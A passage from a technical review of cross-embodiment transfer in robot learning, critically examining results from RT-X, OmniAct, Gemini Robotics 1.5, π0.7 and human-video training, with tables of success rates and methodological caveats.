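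Software has to compute all this from a model of the robot and the known position of each camera, so the method uses measurement for some of what the network would otherwise have to learn. An error in the model or a camera position would give the network a wrong description of the body.

The output has 12 slots, in the same order as the input. Fan and colleagues put the padding at the front, so the gripper stays in the last slots however many joints come before it. This avoids the mismatch between the UR5e and the Franka. OmniAct predicts the joint motions and the gripper's motion, and the robot's controller uses both. The training error excludes the empty slots. Because the input contains the joints' positions and axes, the network can in principle adapt its approach to a particular arm, which is difficult for a policy that outputs only hand positions and has no description of the links.

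In simulation, removing the graph lowered the success rate by only 5.1 percentage points, and Fan and colleagues conclude that images and joint readings already give the network some information about the body. Suzuki, Liu and colleagues (2026) add related information to π0.5 in *Embedding Morphology into Transformers for Cross-Robot Policy Learning*. They give each joint its own tokens and a description, and encourage the transformer to pass information between joints that a link connects. They report that the modified model consistently outperforms the original π0.5 on several embodiments.

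### How much of the body gap does engineering remove?

The designs divide the work between learning and engineering in different places:

| Design | What the network has to learn | What engineers supply |
|---|---|---|
| End-effector command (RT-X, Octo, LAP) | Where the hand should go, given the cameras and gripper | The conversion to joint angles, and motor control |
| Padded joint vector (π0) | The joint angles as well | The order of the entries, and motor control |
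| Layers or prompts for each robot (GR00T N1, X-VLA) | A separate adaptation to each robot in the training data | Training data for each new robot's layers or prompt |
| Latent action (WLA³) | A shared code for changes in the scene, and each robot's own commands | The controller for those commands |
| Joint graph (OmniAct) | Joint and hand motions that suit the described body | A model of the robot, camera positions, and a controller for both outputs |

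If a policy outputs only where the hand should go, as in the first row, it treats every arm as a gripper floating in space, and the controller handles the links and joints. When such a policy works on two different arms, it has transferred a path for the hand, and an engineer has made that path portable. A defender of the old argument for rewards could object that the body never really changed, because the interface hid the differences between the arms from the policy.

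This objection is right about the joints. If an end-effector policy succeeds on a second arm, that is no evidence that copying taught the network that arm's kinematics, because the controller supplied them. Policies that output joint commands are a better test of whether copying teaches kinematics. The objection also applies to much current work. Liu and colleagues mention two systems from 2026, Qwen-RobotManip and GR00T N1.7, that still describe motion by what the end effector does.

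But a shared interface doesn't make transfer automatic. Zha and colleagues found that earlier VLAs with a unified end-effector format had little or no success on new robots, which suggests that the controller can't make up for every difference between bodies. They write that even a different gripper or a moved wrist camera can be enough to cause failure. They also point to RDT2, whose developers reported transfer to new robots on the assumption that the gripper and wrist camera matched those used to collect the data. This fits a division in which the controller handles a new arm, while the learned policy has to handle everything beyond the wrist, including changes to the gripper and the camera's view.

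The controller doesn't compensate for several differences between robots. A longer fingertip changes where the hand should stop, and a wider gripper may have to grasp a cup by the rim when a narrow one could grasp the handle. Moving the camera changes how positions in the image correspond to distances in the room, and the network has to learn this because the controller doesn't use the image.

Reach and contact matter too. Fan and colleagues list a reach of 0.76 m for the OpenYAM, a light arm, and 1.21 m for the Franka, so the OpenYAM cannot reach some hand positions that suit the Franka. They give the OpenYAM's joints a stiffness value of 30 and the Franka's a value of 3,500. If both arms receive a command to put the hand slightly below a table top, the Franka will press much harder, and the seven numbers do not specify force.

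Fan and colleagues also trained a policy called UMI on the same simulated robots and camera views but without the joint graph. It performed fairly close to OmniAct in simulation and on a real Franka, but failed all 20 trials on the OpenYAM, where OmniAct usually succeeded. This result covers only one task on one unusual arm, but it is consistent with a shared format that works well for typical bodies and leaves out something that matters for extreme ones.

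## What did the Open X-Embodiment experiments find?

O'Neill and colleagues built the two RT-X models in 2023 to test whether robots in different laboratories could learn from one another's recordings. Their tests cover (a), improvement at a robot's own tasks, and (b), skills borrowed from another robot, on the four-part scale. They found good evidence of borrowed skills on one robot. Performance on familiar tasks improved in laboratories with little data of their own, but the smaller model did worse on robots that already had plenty of data.

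The paper was one of two winners of the best conference paper award at ICRA, a major robotics conference, according to IEEE RAS's *RAS Congratulates the Honorees at the ICRA 2024 Awards Ceremony* (2024). Later systems have far surpassed it, but surveys still cite its scores as evidence of transfer. Some of those scores support weaker conclusions than O'Neill and colleagues drew.

### Twenty-two bodies in the dataset, nine in the models

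The full dataset contains a million trajectories from 22 embodiments, spread unevenly across skills and robots. O'Neill and colleagues count 527 skills. Most are kinds of picking and placing, but there are many rarer ones, such as wiping and assembling. The Franka arm appears in the most datasets and the most visually distinct scenes. The xArm and the Google Robot, a mobile manipulator, supply the most trajectories because of a few very large collections.

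Neither RT-X model was trained on the full Open X-Embodiment dataset. The team kept adding datasets after running the experiments, so the models learned from the 12 available at the time, which cover nine manipulators. *Scaling up learning across many different robot types*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the work (Vuong and Sanketi, 2023), describes RT-1-X as trained on the Open X-Embodiment dataset, so a reader could easily conclude that all 22 robots had contributed to the results.

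RT-1-X uses the network design from *RT-1* (2022), which Google researchers first trained on more than 130,000 episodes from 13 robots of one kind. RT-1-X takes in the instruction and the 15 most recent camera images. RT-2-X, with 55 billion parameters, is about 1,600 times as large and starts from the vision-language model PaLI-X. During robot training, about half of its examples came from PaLI-X's original web data. Both models learn by cloning and output gripper commands in the same seven-number format.

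The team ran 3,600 trials on six robots and compared the RT-X models with two kinds of baseline. The first, called the "Original Method", is the model that a dataset's creators built and trained on that dataset alone. The second is RT-1 trained on the same single dataset. RT-1 and RT-1-X share a network design, so a difference between their scores should come from the training data.

### Laboratories with little data

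Five of the tests took place in university laboratories with small datasets. The robots handled objects on a table at the University of Southern California, routed a cable through a metal guide and wiped a surface in two laboratories at Berkeley, opened a cabinet door at New York University, and operated buttons on a cardboard box at Freiburg.

RT-1-X beat the Original Method on four of the five datasets. O'Neill and colleagues report that its mean success rate was 50% higher, in relative terms, than that of either the Original Method or RT-1. Vuong and Sanketi give the means as 63% for RT-1-X and 41% for the original methods, a difference of 22 percentage points. They also write that RT-1-X "consistently outperforms" those methods, which overlooks the fifth laboratory, where it did not.

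This is a real gain of type (a), and the comparison with RT-1 rules out the network design as the explanation. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the gain to training on the pooled data, which seems right. But the pool added more than other bodies, including much more data, and the RT-1 design needs a lot of data. When the RT-1 team kept all the tasks but cut the recordings to 51% of the original number, success on familiar tasks fell from 97% to 71%. At 22% of the recordings, it was 59%. A laboratory's small dataset is too little for this network, so more data of almost any relevant kind might have helped.

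For some laboratories, the extra data probably included recordings from their own kind of arm. O'Neill and colleagues count six robots in the whole study. Two of these, the WidowX and the Google Robot, were in the large-data tests, which leaves four for the five laboratories, although Vuong and Sanketi refer to five different robots there. At least two of the laboratories therefore seem to have used the same kind of arm, and each could have benefited from the other's recordings without any transfer between bodies.

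### Robots with plenty of data

The other tests of familiar tasks used two robots with large datasets. One laboratory at Stanford and one at Berkeley tested the WidowX, a small arm whose data is the Bridge dataset. The team tested the Google Robot, whose data comes from the RT-1 project, on six skills from that project.

| Model | Robot data used in training | WidowX at Stanford | WidowX at Berkeley | Google Robot |
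|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Method | Bridge only | 13% | 13% | not tested |
| RT-1 | The tested robot's dataset only | 40% | 30% | 92% |
| RT-1-X | Nine manipulators | 27% | 27% | 73% |
| RT-2-X | Nine manipulators | 50% | 30% | 91% |

RT-1-X did worse than RT-1 in all three tests, by 13, 3 and 19 points. Adding the other robots' data lowered the scores of the same network on the same robot, which is called negative transfer.

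O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, meaning that a network of 35 million parameters is too small to learn from such varied data. An earlier result fits that explanation. When the RT-1 team added 209,000 episodes from a single other robot, a Kuka arm, the Google Robot's success on its original tasks fell by only 2 points. The design could apparently handle one more body with little loss of performance, but not eight. The scores don't rule out other causes, though, such as each robot's own recordings making up a smaller share of the training data.

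O'Neill and colleagues overstate the larger model's results when they write that RT-2-X outperforms both the Original Method and RT-1. It beat the Original Method in both tests that included that comparison, but it beat RT-1 only at Stanford, tied with it at Berkeley, and came one point behind on the Google Robot. The Stanford result may not mean much. All the WidowX percentages are consistent with 30 trials per model, and if there were 30, Stanford's 50% against 40% is 15 successes against 12, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the table's caption, they understate RT-1-X's results by writing that it performs worse than the Original Method, although it scored twice as high on the WidowX.

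Comparing RT-2-X with RT-1 also can't show what the other robots' data contributed, even if the gap is large and reliable, because the two models differ in size and web pre-training as well as in robot data. Measuring that contribution requires a comparison with RT-2, the same large network trained without the other robots' data. O'Neill and colleagues made this comparison on the Google Robot, in a separate test with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and environments. RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials and RT-2-X in 61%.

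They did not find this surprising, since RT-2 already generalizes well in these respects thanks to its vision-language model. But at least for the kinds of task that the robot's own data covers, it leaves little support for their conclusion that data from other robots can improve performance in data-rich settings when the network is large enough. The results do support the weaker conclusion that a large network can train on data from eight other manipulators without getting noticeably worse.

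### Skills recorded on a WidowX and tried on the Google Robot

The results are stronger on whether a robot can learn a skill from another robot's recordings. *RT-1* had already described one attempt, using data from a Kuka arm that repeatedly picked objects out of a bin under the control of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The Google Robot had no demonstrations of bin-picking. When trained only on the Google Robot's data, the RT-1 model succeeded at the task 22% of the time, and adding the Kuka data raised this to 39%. The model scored zero when trained on the Kuka data alone, so that data helped the Google Robot only when the network had also seen how the Google Robot itself moves.

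O'Neill and colleagues tested the idea again with a larger model and more robots in their emergent skills evaluation. They gave the Google Robot tasks involving objects and skills that appear in the Bridge data from the WidowX but not in the data used to train RT-2. Many of the examples involve spatial words. An operator might ask the robot to move an apple near a cloth, on it, or between a can and an orange. The researchers found that changing only the preposition changed the motion.

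| Model (55 billion parameters) | Robot data used in training | Skills from the WidowX data | Unfamiliar objects and scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 | Google Robot only | 27.3% | 62% |
| RT-2-X | Nine manipulators | 75.8% | 61% |
| RT-2-X without Bridge | The same pool minus the Bridge data | 42.8% | 54% |

The comparison between the two versions of RT-2-X is the best-designed part of the study. Both have the same network, size and pre-training, but one was trained without Bridge, the dataset that contains the skills. Removing Bridge lowered the score on those skills by 33 points. It also lowered the score on unfamiliar objects and scenes by 7 points, so Bridge seems to have had some general value, but a general effect of that size can't account for most of the 33-point drop. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that transfer from the WidowX "may indeed be responsible" for the additional skills,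 and that caution seems about right.

Even when trained without Bridge, RT-2-X scored 15.5 points higher than RT-2, so the other datasets also helped. The experiment doesn't show why, but those datasets may have included similar tasks performed by other robots, or the model may have learned more from a wider range of instructions.

The result is often summarized as a threefold improvement, since 75.8 is about 2.8 times 27.3, but it applies only to this set of tasks. In their closing discussion, O'Neill and colleagues describe it as a roughly threefold improvement in generalization, although their test on unfamiliar objects and scenes showed no improvement. Vuong and Sanketi make a still broader claim, that data from multiple robots tripled the model's performance on "real-world robotic skills".

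Even without data from other robots, RT-2 could do these tasks more than a quarter of the time. The Google Robot could already pick things up and move them to a target. It may have mostly lacked the ability to recognize the objects and to tell which spot "near" or "between" refers to. The WidowX recordings could teach both without teaching anything about how to move the Google Robot's arm. The right place for an apple is also the same whichever arm carries it. The test therefore doesn't address the narrower form of the old argument, because it never required the Google Robot to do something that would have been wrong for the WidowX.

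### Size, image history and web pre-training

O'Neill and colleagues also varied the design of RT-2-X, with the full robot pool in every case:

| Parameters | Past images | Web data | Skills from the WidowX data | Unfamiliar objects and scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 billion | None | Pre-training, and during robot training | 75.8% | 61% |
| 5 billion | None | Pre-training, and during robot training | 14.5% | 30% |
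| 5 billion | 2 | Pre-training, and during robot training | 44.4% | 52% |
| 5 billion | 2 | Pre-training only | 48.7% | 47% |
| 5 billion | 2 | None | 0% | 1% |

Giving the smaller model a short history of images tripled its success rate on the skills borrowed from the WidowX data. O'Neill and colleagues understate the effect of model size, because they compare the 55-billion-parameter model with the 5-billion-parameter model that had image history. When neither has image history, the larger model scores 75.8% and the smaller one 14.5%. That 14.5% is only about half of what RT-2, a larger network, scored with no WidowX data, so having the right demonstrations in the training data was not enough.

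Without web pre-training, the model failed almost completely on both tests. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, which differ only in whether the network started from web-trained weights. It shows that a network of this size couldn't learn to control a robot from the pooled robot data alone, much less transfer skills between robots. RT-1-X also relied on pre-training, because its image encoder had trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and a pre-trained model represented the instruction. Every RT-X model that worked therefore combined robot demonstrations with knowledge of images and language from elsewhere. Some of what looks like transfer between robots may depend on that knowledge. If a network already represents an apple the same way in two laboratories, a demonstration from one is much easier to use in the other.

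Training on web data alongside robot data made little difference when the network started from web-trained weights. It lowered one score by about 4 points and raised the other by 5. Earlier work on RT-2 had found that including web data helped, and O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the new robot data was varied enough to make web data less necessary.

### How much did the other bodies contribute?

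The team measured all the gains by comparing a policy trained with other robots' data to one trained without it. That data included new objects, rooms, camera angles and instructions as well as new bodies. The team did not run the control needed to separate the effects of these differences, which would have added an equal amount of data from the same kind of robot, preferably showing the same tasks.

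For the borrowed skills, the control would have been a policy trained on recordings of the Bridge tasks made on the Google Robot itself. If that policy had also scored about 76%, the change of body would not have reduced performance. If it had scored 95%, a good part of what a policy could learn from the demonstrations would have failed to transfer between the robots. Without the control, we can't tell which of these is closer to the truth.

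New objects alone can produce gains as large as those in the skills test. The RT-1 team showed this by adding simulated recordings of their robot handling objects it had never encountered in reality, without involving a second kind of robot. On the real robot, success with those objects rose from 23% to 87%, close to its score with familiar ones. When the instruction also called for a skill the robot had never practised with the object, success rose from 7% to 33%. The tasks differed from the Bridge ones, so the sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable, but the results make it quite believable that RT-2-X gained mainly from seeing more objects in more arrangements.

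The variety of the data seems to matter independently of its amount. In another RT-1 experiment, removing a quarter of the tasks cut the average score on the generalization tests from 73% to 54%, though 97% of the recordings remained. Pooling data from many laboratories would add this sort of variety even if every laboratory owned the same arm. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026), a later study of which robot data to collect, found that greater variety helps mainly with differences in viewpoint and appearance.

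None of this matters much to a laboratory deciding whether to use the pool, because the data already exists and recording as much on its own robot would be expensive. But what exactly transferred matters to the old argument about rewards and copying. The WidowX recordings did help the Google Robot, whichever ingredient was responsible, so a demonstration can be useful to a body other than the one that gave it. The results don't show that a policy trained on many bodies learns how the right behaviour changes from one body to the next.

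### No unseen robots, and no rule for when transfer happens

Every robot in the tests had contributed data to the training pool. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study generalization to new robots, so the RT-X results provide no evidence on (c) or (d) and can't refute the literal claim that a copied policy fails on every body it didn't learn from. Later systems were tested on unseen bodies. The robots were also fairly alike. All could follow commands to a single gripper, and the team notes that it didn't consider robots with very different sensors or ways of moving.

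The Open X-Embodiment paper also acknowledges that it has no criterion for predicting when other robots' data will help. Its scores suggest a rough pattern for the small network, RT-1-X, which did better with other robots' data where a laboratory had little of its own and worse where it had a lot. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes these results similarly and adds that transfer also depends on how well the pooled data represents the target robot.

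*Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) trained policies for walking robots on pooled recordings, using reinforcement learning rather than cloning. When much of the data came from poor performances, two humanoids with few similar robots in the pool did markedly worse than when they trained on only their own data. The four-legged robots, which supplied the largest share of the recordings, seemed to benefit. Pooling can therefore hurt a robot that has little similar data, as well as help it.

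## Can a robot perform a skill that was demonstrated only on another body?

The skills RT-2-X learned from the WidowX data were mostly about which object to move and where to put it. Transferring a movement that the target robot's own recordings don't contain is harder. Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence have both since reported successes at this. In the most striking one, a pair of industrial arms folded t-shirts, although the training data had no examples of those arms folding laundry.

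These experiments test (b), a known robot performing a skill recorded only on another, and both companies tested their own systems.

### Twenty-eight borrowed tasks on three robots

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Abdolmaleki, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind policy that controls three robots with the same weights. The robots are ALOHA, a two-armed system that mostly does tabletop work; a pair of Franka arms; and Apptronik's Apollo, a humanoid with multi-fingered hands. The policy was trained on robot data covering thousands of tasks, along with text, images and video from the internet.

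To measure transfer, the researchers picked 28 tasks that they had recorded on one robot and tested them on another:

| Robot tested | Robot that supplied the recordings | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | Franka pair | 10 | Hanging tape on a wall hook, unplugging a cable |
| Franka pair | ALOHA or Apollo | 11 | Opening a drawer by its knob, putting socks in a bag |
| Apollo | ALOHA | 7 | Pushing a door aside, wiping a pear with a towel |

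The ALOHA tasks are the most informative about movement. ALOHA's recordings contain little up-and-down reaching, while the Franka recordings include taking tools off a vertical panel and hanging them back up. Abdolmaleki and colleagues write that this goes beyond ALOHA's typical range of motion, so a policy that hangs up a roll of tape with ALOHA needs more than the ability to recognize the tape and the hook. Some other tasks are less demanding, such as putting a computer mouse in a bin, which is ordinary picking and placing. The researchers also deliberately gave the Franka pair some easy packing tasks.

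Abdolmaleki and colleagues compared three ways of training the network: on the tested robot's data alone, on pooled data from all three robots, and on the pooled data with a method called Motion Transfer. Operators switched between the models at the same robot station, so that differences between machines or changes in the surroundings would affect all the models about equally. The networks trained on one robot did poorly, as expected, since their data lacked the skills. The network trained on pooled data with Motion Transfer did much better. The scores appear only in charts, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps.

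Their main measure gives credit for partial progress, so a robot can score high without completing the task. In the tape task, the robot earns 0.8 for carrying the tape towards the hook and 0.9 for trying to hang it. A robot that tried every time and never succeeded would average 0.9. The researchers also plot the rate of complete successes for this benchmark, and they write that the transfer led to finished tasks as well as partial progress.

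### How the gain depended on each robot's own data

Pooling had different effects on the three robots. ALOHA had a large dataset, and adding the other robots' recordings did little for it until the researchers also used Motion Transfer. The Franka pair had a moderate amount of data and benefited from both pooling and Motion Transfer. Apollo had little data and gained the most from pooling, but Motion Transfer added less.

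In the ALOHA test, the pool contained Franka recordings of the same tasks, but ordinary pooled training made only limited use of them. Having the right demonstrations in the data is evidently not enough to ensure that a skill transfers, as the smaller versions of RT-2-X also suggested.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest that Motion Transfer helped Apollo less because a humanoid differs so much from the other two robots. That is plausible, but Apollo also had the least data and faced a different set of tasks, and an experiment with only three robots can't separate these explanations. The effect of pooling alone does resemble the RT-1-X results, in which pooling helped laboratories with little data but not robots with plenty.

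The paper describes Motion Transfer only as a new architecture and training recipe that aligns the different robots and extracts what they have in common. That is too little detail for another laboratory to reproduce the method, and it also makes the result harder to interpret. If the method gives the network information about each robot's geometry, as OmniAct's joint graph does, then engineers supplied part of what appears to be learned transfer. If it doesn't, the result is better evidence of what a network can learn from recordings alone.

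The comparison also leaves out a fourth case, a network with Motion Transfer trained on one robot's data. Motion Transfer includes a change of architecture that might improve the network in general, so part of its advantage over ordinary pooled training could be unrelated to combining bodies. The poor scores of the single-robot networks do suggest that the skills came from the other robots' recordings, because the tested robot had no recordings of those skills.

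### A pair of UR5e arms folds a t-shirt

Folding cloth takes a series of precise grasps, and a small error in one fold can spoil the next. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its folding data on a robot with two light, six-joint arms. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on a pair of UR5e arms. These are longer and much heavier, have differently shaped grippers, and stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. The company's operators found them harder to control remotely and less suited to precise grasps.

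The training data included recordings of the two UR5e arms putting a pouch in a backpack and nesting plastic food containers, so the network was trained on examples of how the robot's joints, grippers and cameras behave. The data had no recordings of the UR5e arms folding laundry.

Each trial began with a t-shirt lying flat on the table, which is easier than starting with one in a basket, as in the company's other laundry tests. The robot could earn one point for each of three folds and up to three more for the quality of the result. Only a score of six counted as a success.

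For comparison, Ai and colleagues recruited ten of their most experienced operators, who had each controlled robots remotely for about 375 hours on average. The operators knew the lighter robot well but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each made three attempts without practice, with the same starting position, time limit and scoring as the policy.

| Who controlled the UR5e arms | Average share of the points | Success rate |
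|---|---|---|
| Experienced operators, first three attempts | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 with generated goal images | 85.6% | 80% |

The success rates are almost the same, but they are less precise than they look. Ten people making three attempts each gives 30 trials, and no whole number of successes in 30 gives 80.6% (24 gives 80% and 25 gives 83.3%). Either the number of trials or the averaging must have differed from the description. Ai and colleagues don't state how many trials the policy had. If it also had 30 and succeeded in 24, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 63% to 90%. The scores therefore support the claim that the policy was roughly as good as these operators, but not that the two were equal.

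The operators' scores are also an unusual baseline, because they measure how well people steer an awkward machine in their first few tries at a task, which may be well below what the machine can do. The experiment included no policy trained on folding demonstrations from the UR5e arms, so we can't tell how much the change of body reduced performance. Elsewhere, Ai and colleagues give a rough indication, reporting success rates that often exceed 90% for tasks in the training data but fall between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. The two groups contain different tasks, so the lack of training data may explain only part of the gap.

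Simpler tasks transferred with less sophisticated models. When the recordings of the backpack and food-container tasks came only from the UR5e pair, the older π0.6 did well on the smaller two-armed robot, although π0.5 did very poorly on at least the larger changes of body. π0.7 clearly beat both predecessors at putting shirts in a bag with a single UR5e arm, a task recorded on the smaller two-armed robot. Its training data and inputs also changed between versions, so we can't tell from this comparison which change was responsible.

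### From a picture of the next step to joint commands

π0.7 could fold on the UR5e arms without goal images, but it got its best results with them. A second network, which Physical Intelligence calls a world model, generates these images from the current camera images and the next instruction. They show how the scene should look once the robot has completed that step, and π0.7 receives them along with its usual inputs. The world model generates new ones when the instruction changes or after four seconds, whichever comes first.

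The world model has 14 billion parameters and started as a general program for generating and editing images. Physical Intelligence trained it further on robot recordings, first-person videos of people, and other images and video. During π0.7's training, a quarter of the examples included goal images. Some were real frames from later in the recording. The world model generated the others, so that the policy would learn to tolerate imperfect images.

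This divides the folding problem in two. The world model has to predict images of a UR5e gripper holding a shirt, although it has no recordings of that robot doing so. The policy has to find joint movements that lead from the current images to the generated ones. Ai and colleagues compare this second problem to inverse dynamics, here meaning inferring the action that connects two moments. UR5e recordings of other tasks help with this because a joint movement changes the camera image in much the same way whether the object is a shirt or a plastic box.

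Ai and colleagues suggest that the images help by providing visual analogies between the source and target robots. Their experiment shows that the images improved folding significantly, but not why. The images may also be more precise instructions than a sentence, since it is hard to describe in words where each corner of a half-folded shirt should lie.

A goal image, like a reward, specifies an outcome without listing the joint commands that produce it. It isn't a score, though, and it specifies more than a reward for a folded shirt would. The wrist-camera views also indicate how the gripper should approach the cloth. Both networks learned from recorded examples, and the UR5e arms, unlike the altered ant, didn't practise the task before the test.

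In the reported cross-embodiment tests, π0.7 produced joint commands, so the policy itself, not the controller, had to handle the differences between arms. It had learned to control the UR5e's joints from that arm's other tasks, however, so the UR5e folding test doesn't show that it could control the joints of an unfamiliar arm.

The robot also grasped the cloth differently. People controlling the lighter arms often tilted the gripper to press the fabric against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e arms, π0.7 approached from directly above, which suits their shape and position better. Ai and colleagues present this as a strategy that emerged for the new body. Replaying the source robot's hand motions would not have produced it.

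But the vertical approach may not have been new to the UR5e arms. They could have used it to pick up other objects in the training data, and the network could have combined that grasp with the lighter robot's order of folds. This would still be useful transfer, and it would explain the change of grasp without the network inventing a movement that no robot had demonstrated.

### How new was the skill?

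To show that a robot performed a skill without training data for it, researchers need to know what the data contained. That is difficult for π0.7, whose training data includes the company's recordings, public robot datasets, first-person human videos and material from the web. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that related skills may appear in the data under another label or as an incidental part of another task.

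In a test by Physical Intelligence, a robot had to open an air fryer, put in a sweet potato and close it again. The company's own robot data had no episodes of this task, but the human videos and outside datasets included similar appliances in other contexts. The robot couldn't complete the task from a single request, so a person had to coach it through the steps with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato". Physical Intelligence later trained a separate high-level policy on those instructions, and the robot then did about as well without the coach.

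If the outside datasets showed a different robot using an air fryer, the test would be weaker evidence that π0.7 can perform a new task, but it could be evidence that a skill transferred from one body to another. The reported comparisons don't identify which recordings made the difference. Ai and colleagues respond to doubts about novelty by arguing that "remixing" known skills is the essence of compositional generalization, and that the practical benefit is similar whether or not every part is new. That is a fair answer if the goal is a robot that can use an air fryer, but it doesn't show how well a skill transfers to bodies unlike the one that demonstrated it.

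The folding claim is easier to check, because it requires only that the training data contained no folding by the UR5e arms. The data was supposed to include folding by other robots. The claim's weakness is that some of the source data came from policies that reinforcement learning had already improved. Physical Intelligence had trained versions of an earlier system, π*0.6, with rewards for folding laundry, building boxes and making espresso, and π0.7 then learned from recordings of those versions at work.

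Ai and colleagues don't say what share of the data came from the reward-trained policies. In one test, they removed all recordings of robots running autonomously during evaluations, including those of the reward-trained policies. π0.7 then did significantly worse on the espresso, box and laundry tasks, most noticeably in successes per hour. They didn't report the same test for shirt folding on the UR5e, so it is unknown how much these recordings contributed to transfer. Rewards may have made the demonstrations better, but π0.7 still learned to fold by copying, with no reward for folding on the UR5e arms.

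### People as another kind of robot

Human video would be a far larger source of demonstrations if robots could learn from it directly. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) treats people as one more embodiment. The researchers, from Physical Intelligence and the Georgia Institute of Technology, used Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model.

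Volunteers or staff wore a camera on the head and, in some recordings, one on each wrist. Software reconstructed the head camera's motion and the positions of 17 points on each hand. It then used the palm, middle finger and ring finger to define a hand pose that could stand in for a gripper's pose. The policy learned to predict the hand's path with the same objective it used for a robot's end effector, and also learned to predict short descriptions of the next subtask. The researchers didn't try to turn finger movements into commands to open or close a gripper, because these are hard to estimate from video. The policy learned those commands only from robots.

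For each test, Kareer and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on equal proportions of human data and recordings of the most similar robot task. The human recordings totalled 14 hours across the four tasks, and each set contained something that the robot data lacked:

| Task | What the human recordings added | Fine-tuned on robot data only | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen used in the test | 32% | 71% |
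| Tidying a dresser | The home used in the test | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The scores for the first two tasks are success rates, while the others measure how many objects or eggs the robot placed correctly. Kareer and colleagues write that human data nearly doubled performance. It did so on the spice rack and dresser tasks, but the simple average of all four scores rose from about 42% to 66%, an increase of a little more than half.

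The gains are still substantial, but they don't show a robot learning an unfamiliar movement from a person. The robots had already tidied other spice racks and dressers, cleared tables and placed eggs in cartons. Without the human data, the robot put eggs in the two cartons more or less at random. From the videos it learned to sort them by colour, a rule that is the same for a hand and a gripper. ALOHA's wall-hanging tasks were more demanding because they required motions outside its usual range.

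Kareer and colleagues also varied the robot data used to pre-train the model before fine-tuning it on human data. They found that human data helped only once the pre-training was diverse enough, and that it helped most when the robot data covered many tasks, scenes and robot bodies. Their definition of diversity combined all three, so the finding doesn't show that the number of robot bodies alone was decisive.

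They propose that diverse pre-training leads the network to represent similar human and robot scenes in similar ways. To examine this, they plotted the network's internal vectors using t-SNE, which shows vectors as points on a plane and tries to keep similar ones close together. Without robot pre-training, the human and robot points formed separate groups. As the pre-training became more diverse, the groups overlapped more and the policies made better use of human data. This fits the proposed explanation but doesn't show that the overlap caused the transfer, because both changes could be separate results of better pre-training.

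### Which parts of a human movement help a robot?

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), by a Tsinghua-led team outside Physical Intelligence, measures whether more human data helps. The team trained its own models, so this isn't an independent test of π0.5 or π0.7. The full training set had about 1,853 hours of first-person human recordings and 354 hours of robot recordings. The team used 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% or all of the human data, while keeping the robot data and the amount of training on it fixed.

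They tested a VLA and a world-action model, which learns to predict future video as well as actions. Both used the same format for human and robot hands, with the position and rotation of each wrist and all ten fingertips. The robot data came from a pair of real XHand robot hands and from RoboCasa-GR1, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. They then measured how accurately each model predicted the actions in robot recordings kept out of training.

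| Change when human data rose from 1% to 100% | VLA | World-action model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist-position error, real XHand robot | Fell by 20.2% | Fell by 18.8% |
| Wrist-position error, simulated robot | Fell by 14.6% | Fell by 9.6% |
| Success on simulated tasks after further robot training | Rose from 38.3% to 43.8% | Rose from 39.6% to 45.4% |

More human data made the models better at predicting where a robot's wrist should go, but it didn't consistently reduce errors in wrist rotation or fingertip pose. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the benefit is mostly limited to large movements because human and robot hands differ and because tracking people's hands introduces errors. This fits the decision by Kareer and colleagues to learn gripper commands only from robot data.

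With the full human dataset, the VLA succeeded in 13 more of its 240 simulated trials and the world-action model in 14 more. These gains are modest, and for either model alone could plausibly be due to chance. The models had also trained further on the simulated robot's own recordings before these trials, so the experiment tests whether human data improves a robot's performance on tasks it has recordings for. That is closer to (a) than to performing a skill demonstrated only on another body.

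The variety of the human data also seemed to matter. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the mixed human data with a similar amount from a single collection, EgoDex, wrist-position errors were 2.8 to 5.7 times as high. They caution that the robot training also differed between the two conditions, so variety may not explain the whole gap.

*EgoStudy* used only two sources of robot data and still found a steady reduction in wrist-position error. This counts against reading the earlier result to mean that human data is useless without pre-training on many robots. But Kareer and colleagues set a harder test, in which robots had to cope with a home, an object or a rule that appeared only in the human recordings. *EgoStudy* measured predictions for robots and kinds of task already in the training data. Human recordings might improve a robot's predicted wrist positions well before they can teach it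 a task missing from its own recordings. Testing that would require varying the robot pre-training and the human data together, and measuring success on tasks that only people had demonstrated.

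## Does a copied policy work on a robot absent from its training data?

The training data included recordings of every robot in the folding and wall-hanging tests doing other tasks. Testing (d), an unseen body with no demonstrations, requires a robot that is absent from the training data. In February 2026, Zha and colleagues reported such a test of LAP-3B, the policy whose vision-language model learns to describe the gripper's motion in words. LAP-3B completed more than half of its attempts on three set-ups that were not in its training data.

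### LAP-3B on three unfamiliar set-ups

The researchers used four set-ups, one of which was familiar. DROID is a large collection of recordings from many copies of one standard Franka set-up.

| Set-up | Arm | Cameras | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | Franka, seven joints | External and wrist | Nothing |
| Custom Franka | Franka, seven joints | External and wrist | The gripper and the wrist camera's mounting |
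| Kinova | Kinova, seven joints | External and wrist | The arm |
| YAM | YAM, six joints | External only | The arm |

Each robot attempted two tasks from a list of five: putting an object in a container, clearing a table into a basket, pulling a tissue from its box, moving a flat towel to a basket, and pouring from a bowl. Every policy had 20 attempts per task, and an attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task.

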